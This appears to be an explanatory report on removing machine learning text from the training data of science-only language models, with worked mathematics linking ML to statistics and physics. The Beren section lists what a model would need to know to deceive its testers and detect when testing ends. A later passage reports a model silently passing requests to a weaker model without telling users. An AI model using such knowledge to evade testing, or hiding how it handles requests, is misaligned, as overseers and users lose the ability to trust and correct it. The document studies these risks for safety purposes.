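# Filtering Machine Learning Text out of the Training Data of Science-Only Models

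## What is a science-only model, and why take machine learning out of its training text?

A science-only model is a language model trained only on scientific, engineering and mathematical text. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most of them learn from a wide range of web text, including news, fiction, forums, software and textbooks. The developers of a science-only model would leave most of that out for safety. They hope to build a system that can help with protein folding or theorem proving but has little information about how to manipulate people. One proposal would also leave out machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs improve by fitting themselves to data. Language models are a product of machine learning, so a model trained without text about it would have little information about how people build and improve such systems.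 Removing that text is difficult because machine learning shares much of its mathematics with statistics and optimization, which a science model needs.

### How a language model learns, and where a filter comes in

A language model processes text as tokens, which are typically words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, it is trained on an enormous body of text called the pretraining corpus. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

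Those adjustments are based on a score called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, one in ten gives about 2.3, and certainty gives zero. The average loss over many pages of organic chemistry measures how well the model predicts text on that subject. A model trained on no organic chemistry will normally have a higher loss on those pages than one trained on plenty of it.

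Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining, on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Anyone else who has the weights can use it to teach the model something its developers left out.

A developer who wants to keep a subject out of a model has to remove it from the training data before pretraining starts. The usual tool is a topic classifier, a program that scores each document for how likely it is to belong to the unwanted subject (the target domain). The developer then removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. The AI company Anthropic has done this with potentially harmful information and then pretrained models from scratch on the remaining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment on text about biological hazards, used a similar filter. According to the University of Oxford, that filter combined keyword lists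 with a classifier and removed 8–9% of the data.

Precision and recall measure how well such a filter works. Precision is the share of removed text that belongs to the target domain, and recall is the share of target text that the filter removes. Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 documents, 100 of them about machine learning, and the classifier removes 120, of which 90 are about machine learning. Its precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%, and its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. It has left 10 machine learning documents in the corpus and removed 30 documents on other subjects, perhaps statistics papers.

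At a lower threshold, the classifier might remove 200 documents, 98 of them about machine learning. Recall rises to 98%, but precision falls to 49%, and the corpus loses 102 documents about other sciences, more than a tenth of all it had. Which threshold is better depends on how much a model can learn from the machine learning documents the classifier misses and how useful the other documents it removes would have been.

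### The STEM AI proposal

The idea of a science-only model goes back at least to Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which calls it "STEM AI" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The proposal is to train a model purely on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems, and to use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal computation, to check that this computation concerns only those problems.

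The sandbox is meant to keep out information about people, because a model without a detailed picture of human behaviour should be far worse at tricking humans. Hubinger adds that modelling an agent, such as a person, makes a model more likely to become an agent itself, so a model that never models agents may be easier to control.

He is not especially confident in the scheme. He expects that the best possible STEM AI, in the limit of training, would probably have goals that conflict with ours. He also expects that the sandbox alone would not prevent this, because a model that considers only scientific problems could still create other models that consider more than science. STEM AI also cannot help with alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because that work requires thinking about people. The technology it produced might therefore make advanced AI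 much easier to build without making it any safer.

Hubinger doesn't discuss leaving out machine learning. Read literally, his proposal includes it, because the methods that train neural networks are mathematics and the computing clusters that run them are engineering. Yet two of his worries suggest removing it. A model needs some grasp of machine learning to create other models on purpose, and a STEM AI with that grasp could speed up the building of advanced AI directly, rather than through nanotechnology or brain emulation. His proposal also fits language models only loosely. He wrote about training on problems, whereas a language model learns from papers and textbooks that people wrote for other people, so it will pick up some picture of humans whatever its developers do.

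### Beren's case for removing machine learning research

The AI researcher Beren makes the explicit argument for removal in a forum post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*. The post starts from the fear that a model will acquire goals its makers did not intend, behave well during training because good behaviour gets it released, and then pursue those goals once it is free.

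To do that, Beren argues, the model must know that it is an AI model in training and how stochastic gradient descent works (the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss). It probably needs some indication of its own architecture. It must also know that training differs from deployment, that deployment is likely to come, and what its overseers reward and watch for. To deceive the people who test it, it needs to know that they would shut it down if they found its real aims, that its present situation is almost certainly a test, and how to recognise when the tests are over. If the overseers inspect its internal workings, it must know that methods for doing this exist and roughly how they work.

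Beren thinks a model could not work all this out from scratch, but might with a knowledge base covering most of the internet. Much of the information is in ordinary training data, so removing the documents that contain it is an easy safety measure.

The crude version of the proposal drops whole sources: LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much alignment discussion, and the machine learning section of arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before publication. Beren guesses that this would remove about 80% of the unwanted material. A less drastic method already existed. Authors put a "canary string", a recognisable marker, into a post so that developers can exclude it, but this depends on each author doing so. One reader objected that cutting entire sites was too crude and suggested having GPT-4 search the data for narrow topics, such as how people plan to test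 AIs for deception. Beren agreed that a more targeted filter was possible and described cutting whole sites as the broadest approach that would work.

The 80% is in effect an estimate of recall, and nobody measured it. Later evidence makes it look optimistic. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a list of AI-related terms over a general web corpus and flagged 9.30% of the data. The list was deliberately loose and caught plenty of text that Beren would not mind keeping, so this result does not refute the 80% estimate. But it suggests that writing about AI is scattered across the web rather than concentrated on a few sites.

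Beren answers four objections, and some of the answers carry over to a science-only model better than others.

One objection to filtering is that some safety plans need AI systems to do alignment research, which they cannot do if they have never read any. Beren proposes pretraining the model without this material, checking that it is safe, and only then fine-tuning it on alignment research under close watch. Even then, the training data would exclude exact testing protocols. The objection hardly applies to a model meant to do chemistry.

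Another objection is that removing machine learning papers might make the model worse at everything else, since training on computer code seems to help with general reasoning and these papers might too. Beren would be surprised if this happened, at least from removing forum posts, and would accept some loss. Removing papers may be riskier, because their derivations and experimental write-ups are the kind of text a science-only model is supposed to learn from. Many are also papers in applied statistics.

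Another objection is that good training data is scarce. Beren finds this one the least convincing, since alignment material makes up a tiny fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens, and developers already remove pornography and copyrighted text for reasons that have little to do with safety. That is fair for a general corpus, but a corpus of scientific text is much smaller and arXiv papers make up much more of it, so the same cut would hurt more.

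The last objection is that the filter will miss things and a very capable model will infer the rest. Beren grants that this may be true, but thinks removal would probably have some effect and takes little enough effort to be worth trying. This is the weakest of the four answers because it depends so heavily on the 80%. The objection is also strongest for machine learning, where a model could draw inferences from a great deal of related mathematics.

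### Two reasons that call for different filters

Beren wants to limit what a model knows about its own training and its overseers. Another possible reason to remove machine learning text is to limit how much a model can help anyone, itself included, build better AI. The two aims require removing different documents, though people often conflate them.

A developer worried about help with AI research would filter out different documents from one worried about the model's self-knowledge. The first would remove a proof that a new optimizer converges faster and a manual for training across thousands of chips, but could leave a newspaper story about a company testing its chatbot for deception. The second would remove the story first and might remove the manual, but could leave the proof, from which the model would learn almost nothing about its own circumstances. The two filters overlap, since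 Beren's list includes how gradient descent works, but a model could learn the outline of that from a single paragraph and would need a whole literature to learn how to improve on it.

In a science-only corpus, the self-knowledge filter is probably easier to apply than a filter meant to prevent help with AI research. The corpus already excludes news, fiction and forum threads, so the self-knowledge filter mostly has to remove research on alignment, evaluation and interpretability, which is fairly distinctive. The other filter has to separate machine learning from the neighboring fields of statistics, optimization and scientific computing.

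That second aim, limiting help, matters more in late 2026 than it did when Hubinger wrote. A 5 November study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, though it called that figure uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

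Anthropic has already acted on this concern by limiting what a deployed model will help with. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's safety documentation for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June. The documentation describes limits on the model's help with frontier language-model development, including pretraining pipelines and the design of machine learning chips. According to Fortune (2026), the system passed some of these requests to a less capable model without telling users, and after researchers complained, Anthropic said it would make the safeguards visible. These limits restrict access to knowledge the model still has. Filtering the training data would aim to keep the model from learning it in the first place, which matters most when outsiders can download the weights.

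### Has anyone trained such a model?

As of early December 2026, no published training run was known to have filtered out machine learning text. Research on filtering has covered other subjects, mainly biology, medicine and weapons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review from August 2026, cites biological risk as the area where filtering has worked. It treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones. Its example is offensive and defensive computer security, but machine learning and statistics would be an equally good one.

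The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Tice and colleagues on whether training on text about badly behaved AIs makes a model behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about AI. Their filter removed any document that contained certain terms, including "LLM", "transformer" and the names of AI companies. Other terms, such as "robot", led to removal only when they appeared alongside a hostile word such as "kills". The team tuned the list to catch all 230 of their hand-labelled examples of text about dangerous AIs and similar beings while flagging under 10% of the corpus. They accepted poor precision in return, and the filter would apparently have removed pages about electrical transformers too.

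The keywords that most often triggered the filter were mainly technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks", so the run must have removed a good deal of machine learning text. The filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven general benchmarks and the unfiltered one 0.49, which is mildly encouraging evidence that filtering does little harm to general ability. But the authors meant to preserve basic AI knowledge, gave every model the same later fine-tuning, and did not measure machine learning ability separately, so the run cannot show how much of that ability the filter removed.

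Tice and colleagues' results bear on self-knowledge but don't quite support Beren's argument. Before fine-tuning, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action in 45% of test scenarios and the filtered model in 31%. Adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AIs to the unfiltered corpus lowered the rate to 9%. The tests were two-option questions about what an AI would do, which hardly measure what Beren's argument concerns, namely what a model would need to know to deceive its testers. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering against such deception, because detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model infer when someone is watching.

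Cost only partly explains why this experiment hasn't been done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results, which is surely true at the scale of the leading models. But Tice and colleagues put each of their experiments at about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,000. They have also released their models, so anyone could test what the filtered model knew about machine learning before it was fine-tuned.

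## How much of machine learning is also statistics, optimization and computational science?

Most of the mathematics of machine learning also belongs to an older field, and people in that field often worked it out first. Much less of the engineering overlaps with older fields. A filter for a science-only model would ideally remove the engineering and keep the mathematics, so a developer needs to be able to tell the two apart.

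A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units, and a language model is a very large one. In an FAQ on neural networks, Warren Sarle of the software company SAS wrote that most networks that can learn from noisy data are "similar or identical to statistical methods". A network with no hidden layer, meaning no units between input and output, is basically a generalized linear model, a standard extension of straight-line regression. One of Teuvo Kohonen's networks is very similar to k-means, a common way of sorting data into clusters. The vocabularies differ more than the methods do. For example, a "feature" in machine learning is a predictor, regressor, covariate or explanatory variable in statistics. *Neural nets vs. regression models* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, goes further than Sarle and describes neural nets as a special case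 of statistical models.

That is a fair description of the formulas, but several of the pairs below no longer match once the models are large.

### Gradient descent

The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published gradient descent in 1847, and Lemaréchal (2012), in *Cauchy and the Gradient Method*, explains that he wanted it for astronomy. The orbit of a heavenly body has six unknowns, and their equations were often too complicated to solve by elimination. Cauchy suggested adding up the squares of the equations, which gives a single function that is zero only at a solution, and then minimizing that function by gradient descent.

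Suppose the function has the value $u = f(x, y, z)$ at the current point, with partial derivatives $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. Move each variable a small distance against its own derivative, and

$$f(x-\theta X,\; y-\theta Y,\; z-\theta Z) \approx u - \theta\,(X^2 + Y^2 + Z^2).$$

The bracket is a sum of squares, so a small enough positive $\theta$ makes the function smaller. The method then repeats this step from the new point. Cauchy said little about when this converges and promised a later paper on it, but that paper doesn't seem to exist.

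*Deep Learning: An Introduction for Applied Mathematicians* (Higham and Higham, 2018) gives the training step of a neural network as $p \to p - \eta \nabla \mathrm{Cost}(p)$. Here $p$ is the list of all the weights, $\nabla \mathrm{Cost}(p)$ is the list of derivatives, and $\eta$ is the quantity Cauchy wrote as $\theta$. Numerical analysts call $\eta$ the step size, and machine learning researchers call it the learning rate.

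With millions of data points, the full gradient is expensive. Stochastic gradient descent uses the gradient at one randomly chosen data point instead, or the average over a small batch. Its ancestor is a statistics paper, Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*. They imagined an experimenter who can set a level $x$ and observe a noisy response $y$. The average response is an unknown function of $x$, and the experimenter wants the level at which it equals some target $\alpha$. One of their applications is bioassay, for instance finding the dose at which half of all subjects respond when each trial gives only a yes or a no. Their rule is

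$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n(\alpha - y_n).$$

If the response comes out too high, the next dose is lower. The steps $a_n$ have to shrink fast enough that their squares have a finite sum, but slowly enough that the steps themselves add up to infinity. The sequence $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$ meets both conditions.

The procedure becomes stochastic gradient descent when $y_n$ is the slope of the loss at one random data point and $\alpha = 0$. It then searches for the point where the average slope is zero, using the rule $x_{n+1} = x_n - a_n y_n$. Robbins and Monro also suggested averaging several observations taken at one level before moving to the next. Machine learning researchers call such a group of observations a mini-batch.

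The formula carries over to neural networks more easily than the proof does. Robbins and Monro proved convergence for a single unknown, under conditions such as a response that never falls as the level rises. A neural network has many unknowns, and the slope of its loss can rise and fall. Practitioners also don't always shrink the steps. In Higham and Higham's demonstration, the learning rate stays at 0.05 for a million steps, and the loss still falls from 5.3 to 0.00073.

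### The adjoint method and backpropagation

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives with one run forward and one pass backward. Nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the calculation would take a billion and one runs for a billion weights.

*Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) lists several people who arrived at the method, mostly independently. Seppo Linnainmaa of Helsinki used it in 1970 to estimate how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. Chemical engineers had used it for process models about five years earlier, and designers of electronic circuits also had a version in the 1960s. Other early users included weather forecasters and oceanographers, who needed to adjust the starting state of a simulated atmosphere until the simulation matched the observations.

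The method treats a calculation as a chain of simple operations, each of which produces an intermediate value $u_i$ from earlier ones. Write $d_{ij}$ for the derivative of $u_i$ with respect to an earlier value $u_j$ that feeds into it. Write $\bar u_j$ for the derivative of the final result with respect to $u_j$, which numerical analysts call the adjoint. Then

$$\bar u_j = \sum_i \bar u_i\, d_{ij},$$

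where the sum runs over the operations that use $u_j$ directly. The final result has an adjoint of 1, and the calculation works backward from there. The whole gradient costs a small multiple of one run of the original function, however many variables there are. Griewank quotes an observation by the optimizer Phil Wolfe that the ratio is usually about 1.5. The price is memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate values again.

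For a neural network, Higham and Higham give the backward step from one layer to the layer before it as

$$\delta^{[l]} = \sigma'(z^{[l]}) \circ (W^{[l+1]})^{T}\, \delta^{[l+1]}.$$

This is the same recurrence applied to a whole layer at once. $\delta$ is the adjoint of a layer's inputs $z$, $W$ holds the weights, $\sigma'$ is the slope of each unit's response, and the circle means entry-by-entry multiplication. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) calls backpropagation "essentially equivalent" to the general method and credits its popularity mainly to work by Rumelhart and colleagues in 1986.

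Data assimilation fits a physical model to observations over a stretch of time. In *Machine Learning, Deepest Learning*, Abarbanel, Rozdeba and Shirman (2017) argue that this is the same problem as training a network, with time in place of layer number. On this view, a deeper network is like a simulation with shorter time steps. They wrote mainly to bring data assimilation methods into machine learning, but data assimilation also uses machine learning tools. *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* (2024) describes a data assimilation method for weather models that gets its gradients from machine learning software, so forecasters don't have to write an adjoint model by hand. A classifier would have to label that paper as either meteorology or machine learning, although it is both.

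### Ridge regression and weight decay

A model with many adjustable parameters can fit the noise in its data as well as the pattern. One remedy is to penalize large parameters. For a linear model with data matrix $X$, measurements $y$ and parameters $w$, this means minimizing

$$\|Xw - y\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ pulls the parameters harder towards zero. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) traces the penalty to work by the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov in 1943 on ill-posed problems, in which a tiny change in the data can produce a huge change in the answer. Statisticians call it ridge regression, after a 1970 paper by Hoerl and Kennard. Machine learning researchers call it weight decay, and an early paper under that name is by Krogh and Hertz in 1991. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) cites all of these authors.

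The name "decay" makes sense once gradient descent does the minimizing. Let $f$ be the loss without the penalty and add $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to it, with the factor of one half there only for convenience. The penalty contributes $\lambda w$ to the gradient, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

$$w \to w - \eta \nabla f(w) - \eta\lambda w = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta \nabla f(w).$$

In weight decay, each training step first shrinks every weight by the same fraction. With a least-squares loss, the result is "precisely ridge regression", according to *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019).

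*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) proves that adding a penalty on large weights to the loss is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly at each step under plain stochastic gradient descent, but not in general under adaptive methods such as Adam, which are used to train most language models. Adaptive methods rescale the gradient separately for each weight. They rescale the penalty along with it, so some weights shrink faster than others.

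It is also not obvious why weight decay helps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, called the reasons poorly understood and found three effects, depending on the optimizer and the network. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* questions whether preventing overfitting is the main benefit in large language models. A statistics textbook therefore gives the formula, but doesn't explain why to use it in a large model or what value to set.

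### Kriging and Gaussian processes

In 1951 the South African mining engineer Danie Krige published a statistical method for valuing mines on the Witwatersrand, the gold-bearing ridge around Johannesburg. The French mathematician Georges Matheron turned it into a theory in the 1960s, and geologists have called it kriging ever since. The problem is to estimate how much ore lies at a spot where nobody has drilled, given samples from places where somebody has. If the overall mean $\mu$ is known, the estimate at a new location $x_0$ is

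$$m(x_0) = \mu + \mathbf{c}^{T}\mathbf{C}^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \mu\mathbf{1}).$$

The vector $\mathbf{y}$ contains the samples, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, $\mathbf{C}$ describes how strongly the samples vary together, and $\mathbf{c}$ describes how strongly each varies with the value at the new location. Nearby samples usually get more weight, and two samples from almost the same spot split roughly the weight that a single sample there would get.

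Gaussian process regression, a standard tool in machine learning, makes its predictions with exactly this formula. Mohammadi (2026), in *Kriging and Gaussian processes*, matches up the two fields' terms. If the measurements contain no noise, the geologist's "sill" is the process variance in machine learning. The "range", the distance over which samples resemble each other, corresponds to the length-scale. Geologists usually measure how the difference between two samples grows with distance, while machine learning researchers measure how their similarity falls, and one quantity is a constant minus the other.

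Mohammadi also describes how the two methods differ. Kriging looks for the best estimate that is a weighted sum of the samples, without assuming a shape for the probability distribution. A Gaussian process assumes a bell curve, which lets it produce a full distribution. Geologists mostly work in two or three dimensions, while Gaussian processes often have many more inputs. Still, someone who has mastered kriging has very little left to learn about the core of Gaussian processes. *70 years of machine learning in geoscience in review* (2020) notes that spatial statisticians had long used the idea, while others largely ignored it as a general regression method.

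### Kernel regression and attention

Attention is the part of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, that combines information from different positions in a text. It has a close relative in statistics from 1964, when Nadaraya and Watson each proposed estimating an unknown value by a weighted average of known ones:

$$\hat v(q) = \sum_i \frac{K(k_i - q)}{\sum_j K(k_j - q)}\, v_i.$$

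The data points have locations $k_i$ and values $v_i$, and $q$ is the location of interest. The kernel $K$ gives more weight to points closer to $q$. A common choice is the Gaussian, $\exp(-\|k_i - q\|^2 / 2h^2)$, where the bandwidth $h$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The step from here to attention takes three lines of algebra, which Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, set out. Suppose that $q$ and all the $k_i$ are vectors of length one. Then $\tfrac12\|k_i - q\|^2 = 1 - k_i^{T} q$, so each Gaussian weight equals $e^{-1/h^2}$ times $\exp(k_i^{T} q/h^2)$. The factor $e^{-1/h^2}$ is the same for every point and cancels, which leaves

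$$\hat v(q) = \sum_i \frac{\exp(k_i^{T} q/h^2)}{\sum_j \exp(k_j^{T} q/h^2)}\, v_i.$$

That is standard attention, with the $k_i$ as "keys", the $v_i$ as "values" and $q$ as the "query". Transformers usually divide $k_i^{T} q$ by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key, which amounts to a bandwidth of $d^{1/4}$.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls Nadaraya-Watson kernel regression, the 1964 method, an "early precursor" of attention, which seems about right. One difference is that ordinary transformers don't generally force their keys and queries to length one. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points to a bigger difference. Nadaraya and Watson measured similarity by plain distance, whereas attention learns from data what should count as similar. A statistician who knows kernel regression knows the averaging formula, but nothing in the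 formula alone suggests that stacking dozens of learned versions of it would be a good way to predict text.

### Magnets and Hopfield networks

The overlap reaches into physics as well. The Ising model, from the 1920s, describes a magnet as a collection of tiny magnets or "spins", each pointing up ($s_i = +1$) or down ($s_i = -1$). Its energy is

$$E = -\tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j - \sum_i b_i s_i,$$

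where $w_{ij}$ is the strength with which spins $i$ and $j$ pull each other into line and $b_i$ is an outside field.

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used the same energy for a network of neurons. An active neuron corresponds to a spin pointing up and an inactive one to a spin pointing down, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$. The neurons update one at a time, each switching on if its weighted input is positive and off if it is negative. According to *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the energy never increases under this rule, so the network settles into a low point. *Learning About Learning* (2026) describes the model as formally equivalent to an Ising magnet with suitably chosen interactions.

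While physicists typically start from the interactions and work out what states they produce, Hopfield's contribution was to start from the states he wanted, such as a set of stored images, and choose weights that made each one a low point in the network's energy. Given a damaged image, the network tends to settle on the nearest stored one. Ramsauer and colleagues extended the model to continuous values in 2021, and *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (2023) describes a strong link between their version and attention. Attention is therefore related to models in statistical physics as well as in statistics.

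### Fitting a curve to three points

Differences in vocabulary can completely hide the overlap between statistics and machine learning. *Introduction to Nonlinear Regression and Neural Networks*, a chapter in a regression textbook, gives dose-response curves as a typical use of nonlinear regression because the response barely changes at low doses and then climbs in an S-shape.

Suppose a pharmacologist measures responses of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.2 at doses of 0, 1 and 2. The numbers are invented. She wants to fit the curve

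$$f(x) = c\,s(ax + b), \qquad s(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

in which $a$ sets the steepness, $b$ the position and $c$ the height at which the response levels off. For each measurement, the residual $r$ is the curve's value minus the measured one. She looks for the parameters that minimize half the sum of squares, $E = \tfrac12 \sum r^2$. No formula gives the answer directly, so she starts from a guess of $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and improves it.

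| Dose $x$ | Measured $y$ | $z = ax+b$ | Curve $f = s(z)$ | Residual $r$ | Slope $s(1-s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.2689 | 0.1689 | 0.1966 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5000 | −0.2000 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.7311 | −0.4689 | 0.1966 |

With these values $E = 0.1442$. The derivative of $s$ is $s(1-s)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial c} = \sum r\,s = 0.0454 - 0.1000 - 0.3428 = -0.3974,$$

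$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial b} = \sum r\,c\,s(1-s) = 0.0332 - 0.0500 - 0.0922 = -0.1090,$$

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial a} = \sum r\,c\,s(1-s)\,x = 0 - 0.0500 - 0.1844 = -0.2344.$$

All three derivatives are negative, so all three parameters should go up. With a step size of 0.5, Cauchy's rule gives $c = 1.1987$, $b = -0.9455$ and $a = 1.1172$. The curve then passes through 0.335, 0.651 and 0.940, and $E$ drops to 0.0628. The fit is better at doses 1 and 2 but worse at dose 0, where the curve was already too high, and later steps would have to correct that.

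The pharmacologist has just trained a neural network for one step. Its hidden layer has a single neuron.

| In numerical analysis | In machine learning |
|---|---|
| Parameters $a$ and $c$ | Weights |
| Parameter $b$ | Bias |
| S-shaped function $s$ | Activation function |
| Measurements | Training data |
| Sum of squares $E$ | Loss |
| Step size | Learning rate |
| Chain rule, worked from the residuals inward | Backpropagation |
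| One iteration | One training step |

If she had picked one of the three measurements at random and used only its terms, she would have been doing stochastic gradient descent. If she had also shrunk $a$ and $c$ slightly, she would have been using weight decay. A wider hidden layer adds several S-curves together, each with its own $a$, $b$ and $c$. A deeper network feeds the output of one layer of S-curves into the next.

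Higham and Higham do this on a slightly larger scale. Their network has 23 parameters and sorts points on a map into two groups, such as successful and failed oil-drilling sites. They first fit it with MATLAB's general-purpose nonlinear least-squares solver, then train it again with backpropagation and stochastic gradient steps. The two resulting maps differ only slightly.

Textbooks in the retained domains teach this material in both vocabularies. The regression textbook covers nonlinear regression and neural networks in one chapter. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026), on recovering causes from indirect measurements, works through backpropagation for a two-layer network as an example. A filter that cut every such passage would also remove a good deal of ordinary applied mathematics.

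### What the neighbouring fields do not supply

A language model is a much larger curve fit than the pharmacologist's, and most of what its builders know is about problems that never arise when fitting a curve to three data points.

The design of the transformer is one example. Its builders must decide how many layers to stack, how many attention operations to run in parallel in each, where to rescale the numbers so that they don't grow too large or shrink toward zero, and how to represent word order. None of these choices can be derived from kernel regression. Researchers settled most of them by trying alternatives and keeping the ones that trained well.

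A common way to split text into tokens, called tokenization, comes from data compression. It starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. But text about compression would not normally cover how large a language model's vocabulary should be, or how a poor choice affects the model's ability to do arithmetic.

Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as a model and its training data grow. A common form is

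$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $L_0$ is the loss that no amount of either would remove. Any statistician could fit this curve. The constants, however, come from training many models of different sizes, and a developer needs them to decide whether the next unit of computing should go on a bigger model or on more text.

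Training across thousands of chips is a more mixed case. Physicists and climate modellers have long split their calculations over many processors, and they use the same basic operations to add up partial results across machines. But AI companies worked out for themselves how to divide a transformer between chips so that few sit idle, and how to keep a run going for weeks while individual chips fail. Only some of this knowledge is public.

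Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common part of fine-tuning. People compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward model that predicts which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. The usual preference formula comes from a 1952 statistics paper by Bradley and Terry. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is $s(r_A - r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the answers' scores and $s$ is again the pharmacologist's S-curve. Sarle listed reinforcement learning itself among the areas with no close relative in statistics, though he noted that operations research covers it as Markov decision processes. Neither field covers how to combine these parts on a language model without teaching it to flatter the people who grade it.

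Finally, developers have to decide how fast to raise the learning rate at the start and lower it later, how large a batch to use, how many digits to keep in each number, how much weight decay to apply, and what to do when the loss suddenly jumps in the middle of a run. A wrong setting can waste weeks of computing, and theory gives only rough guidance. For example, the formula for weight decay dates from the 1940s, but researchers were still arguing about its purpose in large models in 2023.

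### Three layers of machine learning text

Machine learning text can usefully be sorted into three layers: shared mathematics, machine learning as a scientific tool, and knowledge specific to building large models. These differ greatly in how much their removal would harm a science-only model.

Everything in the pairs above is shared mathematics, and removing it would seriously harm the model's ability to do science. The model would lose the method that fits weather simulations to observations, the standard way of estimating an ore body, a basic remedy for unstable inverse problems and a central model of magnetism. It could hardly do quantitative science without least squares and gradients. A poorly designed filter could remove this mathematics by accident, even though no sensible developer would target it.

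Machine learning as a scientific tool covers text in which researchers use these methods to study something else. For example, they use Gaussian processes to approximate simulations that are too slow to run thousands of times. In geoscience, a review of machine learning covers seventy years. Removing this text would weaken a science-only model's knowledge of some fields much more than others. Weather forecasters could still use conventional numerical models, but machine learning has become the main method for predicting protein structure, and a science-only model that had read nothing about it would be badly out of date. Deleting whole papers would also remove their findings about proteins or rainfall.

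Keeping this layer also has a drawback, because papers of this kind include some training practice. *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* recommends starting with about three iterations and a learning rate of about 0.5, and describes how to tune the learning rate automatically. Those numbers would not help someone training a language model, though the habit of tuning would. For a model meant to do science, most of this layer still looks worth keeping.

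Knowledge specific to building large models is the part of machine learning that a developer could remove with the least harm to the sciences. A chemist doesn't need to know a tokenizer's vocabulary size or the constants in a scaling law. The exceptions are scientists who train their own large models, on protein sequences or decades of weather records, and computer engineers whose work on supercomputers overlaps with distributed training. Removing this knowledge would also do the most to limit a model's help with AI research, provided that the model couldn't work it out from the mathematics left in its training data.

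## How well can a topic classifier tell machine learning from its neighbours?

A developer who wants to remove machine learning text but keep the shared mathematics needs a classifier that can tell them apart across millions of documents. Topic classifiers separate broad subjects well but make many more mistakes between neighbouring specialities. Most available measurements concern other boundaries, such as those between branches of physics or between hazardous and ordinary biology, so they only roughly indicate how well a machine learning filter would perform.

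### How a filter reaches a decision

Running a language model over every document in a large corpus takes a lot of compute, so a filter often starts by checking documents against a keyword list, which takes almost none. For its biology filter, *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous topics and then check each term again. It kept a term only if at least 40% of the term's appearances in a collection of biology papers were in the hazardous ones. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the 6,178 terms on the final list and stayed in the corpus without further checks.

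A trained classifier then scores the documents that the list has flagged. One of the simplest kinds dates back at least to 2003, when researchers tested it on arXiv papers in *Mapping Subsets of Scholarly Information*. For each category, the classifier has a weight $w_i$ for every word and a threshold $b$. If $x_i$ measures how prominent word $i$ is in a document, the score is

$$f = \sum_i w_i x_i - b.$$

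Suppose that "transformer" has a weight of 1, "tokens" a weight of 2 and "voltage" a weight of −2. After subtracting $b = 0.5$, a page that mentions transformers and tokens once each scores 2.5, and one that mentions transformers and voltage once each scores −1.5. The S-curve $1/(1+e^{-f})$, where $f$ is the score, turns these into probabilities of 0.92 and 0.18 that the page is about machine learning. The classifier learns its weights from documents that people or other programs have already labelled.

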